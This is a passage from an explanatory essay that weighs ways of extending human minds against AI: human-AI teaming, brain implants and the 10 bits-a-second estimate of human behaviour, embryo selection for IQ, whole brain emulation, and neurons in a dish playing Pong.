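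Only ten of the studies gave this feedback. Synergy averaged +0.12 in those studies and −0.17 in the others. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative because the estimates are uncertain and no study tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants.

Another remedy is to divide the work between the person and the AI. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when each handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* proposes designing for this from the start, for example by using models of human thinking to train an AI that will work with people. Dividing the work still requires the person to be better than the AI at some part of it.

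Responsibility can also be a reason to keep a person involved, regardless of performance. Microsoft argues that the people who build AI systems can't hand over responsibility for what the systems do. A hospital may want a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis for the same reason. That can justify keeping the doctor even if the AI is more accurate, but it doesn't show that the two think better together.

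### Brain implants

An implant could connect the brain to a computer without going through the eyes and hands. Electrodes record or stimulate neurons, and software translates between neural activity and computer signals. Elon Musk's company Neuralink hopes that a fast enough connection will let people merge their abilities with AI. The implant would leave the whole brain in place, including its ability to learn, and bypass what Neuralink regards as a slow connection to the outside world.

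Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a reason to doubt that the connection is the problem. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For a fast typist, the calculation is

2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

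A character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. After "the next let", for instance, most readers can guess what follows.

Slow fingers don't explain the low figure. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube and then solve it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who memorised one in 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second. That is almost the same rate as for typing, even though the champion's hands had little to do during that time.

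Zheng and Meister's other examples range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is only a rough figure. But it is tiny compared with what the senses collect. Zheng and Meister calculate that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. The brain already discards nearly all of this, so an implant that supplied more data wouldn't obviously help.

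*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises an objection to the estimate by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who say the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Someone who trips and recovers makes many rapid adjustments that the 10-bit estimate doesn't count. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the tasks Neuralink hopes to speed up.

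In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why adding electrodes might not speed up thought. More electrodes record more brain activity, which makes it easier to tell which word a person is preparing to say. But the person still has to decide what to say next and confirm that the computer has chosen the intended word and not a passing thought. Jiang reports Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that typing through an advanced Neuralink might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call. He also notes that all existing measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain.

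Even Paradromics, which makes implants, accepts much of this. Angle's post for the company, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes a bottleneck of less than 50 bits a second across a wide range of tasks.

Implants have most helped people who have lost the use of their bodies. In 2023, research groups at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, enabled two women who could no longer speak intelligibly to communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute. The faster rate is 6.5 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method. That is a large improvement for someone with no other fast way to communicate, but about half the rate of ordinary speech, which is 160 words a minute.

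Writing skills into the brain would be harder still. Playing the piano takes commands suited to the player's own hands, muscles and hearing, so Jiang doubts that one pianist's brain activity would work in another person. Stimulation may still help people learn. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded patterns of brain activity in epilepsy patients as they remembered things correctly, then stimulated the same patients' brains with those patterns. The patients' memory scores improved by about a third. No published trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person learn faster.

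### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection would change people themselves instead of their tools. In fertility treatment, a clinic creates several embryos and can read the DNA of a few cells from each. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. The child still develops an ordinary human brain, so this approach keeps what evolution produced.

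Shulman and Bostrom estimated the possible gains in their 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed that inherited differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The expected gain over an average embryo is then

gain = *m* × 7.5 × *r*

Here *m* is how many standard deviations above the average the best of several random draws usually lies. It is 1.54 for ten embryos. The score's accuracy is *r*, which is 1 if the score ranks the embryos perfectly. Shulman and Bostrom's figures assume perfect accuracy. If genes explain half of the differences in IQ between people, a real score that explained 5% of those differences would have an *r* of about 0.3.

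| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.3 points |

The benefit of each additional embryo shrinks quickly, and most couples have fewer than ten to choose from. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores available at the time. The scores have improved, but they predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, and they are less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants.

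Companies have made bolder claims. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics promised an average gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. A gain that large would require an *r* of about 0.5. By 2025, at least two other American companies were offering parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory by making eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' stem cells. They thought five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 points. Nobody can do this yet. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs using the nuclei of skin cells, but the embryos that grew from them had abnormal chromosomes.

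Even if the method worked, it would be slow. A child from an embryo chosen in 2026 won't start work until the 2040s, by which time AI will have had about two decades to improve. A higher IQ score also isn't the same as better sample efficiency. People with higher scores tend to learn more quickly at school, but nobody has measured how much practice a gain of three points would save.

### Emulating a whole brain

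Whole brain emulation would keep one person's learning machinery and move it to a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom set out the method in a 2008 roadmap:

1. Scanning. Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses.
2. Modelling. They give every neuron and synapse equations that describe how it responds to signals and how it changes with use.
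3. Running. A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons together, and connects the model to a robot or simulated body so that it can sense and act.

In principle, researchers could accurately emulate a brain without knowing why it learns well, just as someone can copy and run a computer program without reading its code. They would still have to understand the brain's parts. A scan shows that a synapse exists and how large it is, but not how experience will change it, so the equations for that change have to come from other experiments.

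In 2024 an international project called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a working model of the brain, with the same simple equations for every neuron. They estimated the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed also became active. Tests on living flies confirmed many of the model's other predictions.

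But the connection strengths in that model never change, so it can't learn. Real flies learn within hours which fruit to avoid. An emulation without that ability would lose what the original argument is based on.

Researchers have mapped only a small piece of the mouse brain in comparable detail. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of its brain, containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare wiring with behaviour.

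Also in 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They filled in the wiring from average measurements, so the result doesn't represent any particular mouse and has none of a mouse's memories or skills. The simulation suggests that, at least for a mouse, computing power is a smaller obstacle than scanning and modelling.

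A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as a fly. When researchers at Harvard and Google scanned a cubic millimetre of human cortex, the images took up 1,400 terabytes. The whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger than that sample, so a full scan at the same resolution would take up well over a billion terabytes.

A map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to reproduce its behaviour. Biologists published the connections of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, yet no model reproduces the full range of the worm's behaviour, including how it learns. The original map couldn't show how strong each connection was, and the neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread beyond the synapses. Better recordings may solve this problem, but nobody knows how much of it will recur in larger brains.

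### Neurons in a dish

Brett Kagan and colleagues, many of them at the Australian company Cortical Labs, used living neurons without the rest of the brain. In a 2022 experiment called DishBrain, they grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered in electrodes and connected the chip to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Pulses from the electrodes indicated where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle.

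The researchers couldn't reward a culture of cells with points, so they needed another kind of feedback. They gave the neurons a regular pulse when the paddle hit the ball and random stimulation when it missed. They based this on a theory that neurons adjust their activity to make their input more predictable. Within five minutes, rallies became longer than in cultures that received no feedback.

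Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues later compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. When each algorithm got only as much play as a culture gets in 20 minutes, the cultures improved more, and the researchers concluded that the neurons were more sample-efficient. If so, part of the human advantage might come from the cells themselves, even without a brain's layout, an animal's drives or a teacher.

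The comparison doesn't establish that much, because the cultures still played very poorly, losing the ball after a hit or two on average. With more practice, the algorithms can learn to play Pong almost perfectly. The three algorithms also dated from 2017 or earlier. EfficientZero, which can learn many Atari games in two hours of play, would have been a stronger baseline.

In 2023, Fuat Balci and colleagues objected to the original paper's use of the words "intelligence" and "sentience" to describe what the cells did. A culture whose activity changes in response to feedback may be adapting in a simple way, and the small improvement makes it hard to tell this apart from learning to play.

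Since 2025 Cortical Labs has sold a machine that keeps a culture of neurons alive for up to six months. The culture lacks most of what makes a person a good learner, and users can't copy what one culture has learned into another. The machine is more useful for studying how neurons change than for extending anyone's mind.

### The limits that come with the brain

The main objection to extending human minds is that an extended brain keeps its weaknesses along with its strengths. A person with an implant still gets tired, forgets things, and has to teach other people by talking or writing. These limits may be hard to remove one at a time.

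Speed is an example. Jiang points out that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold during evolution while the frequencies of their rhythms stayed much the same. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that brains have to keep time with muscles, which work similarly in all mammals. If he is right, the slow pace of human action reflects how the whole brain works, and a faster connection to a computer can't change that. Designers of a separate machine can ignore muscles. The experiments on people working with AI suggest that a weaker human partner can also hold back a stronger machine.

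One argument for extending human minds is that people can already learn, even though nobody can fully explain how. Engelbart wrote that improving people's tools "need not wait upon the understanding of the mental processes" involved. For example, someone can give a surgeon a better display without working out how the surgeon learned to operate.

This reply is strongest when the change to the person is small. Software and current implants barely change the evolved learner, but nearly all its limits remain. Embryo selection stays close to the normal range of human brains, so the child will probably learn well, but the gain is small.

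An emulation could escape far more of the limits. Its owner could copy it after it had learned a trade, and a faster computer might let it think faster than any living person. But it would be a new machine that depended on thousands of modelling decisions, and nobody would know until it ran whether it had kept the original's ability to learn.
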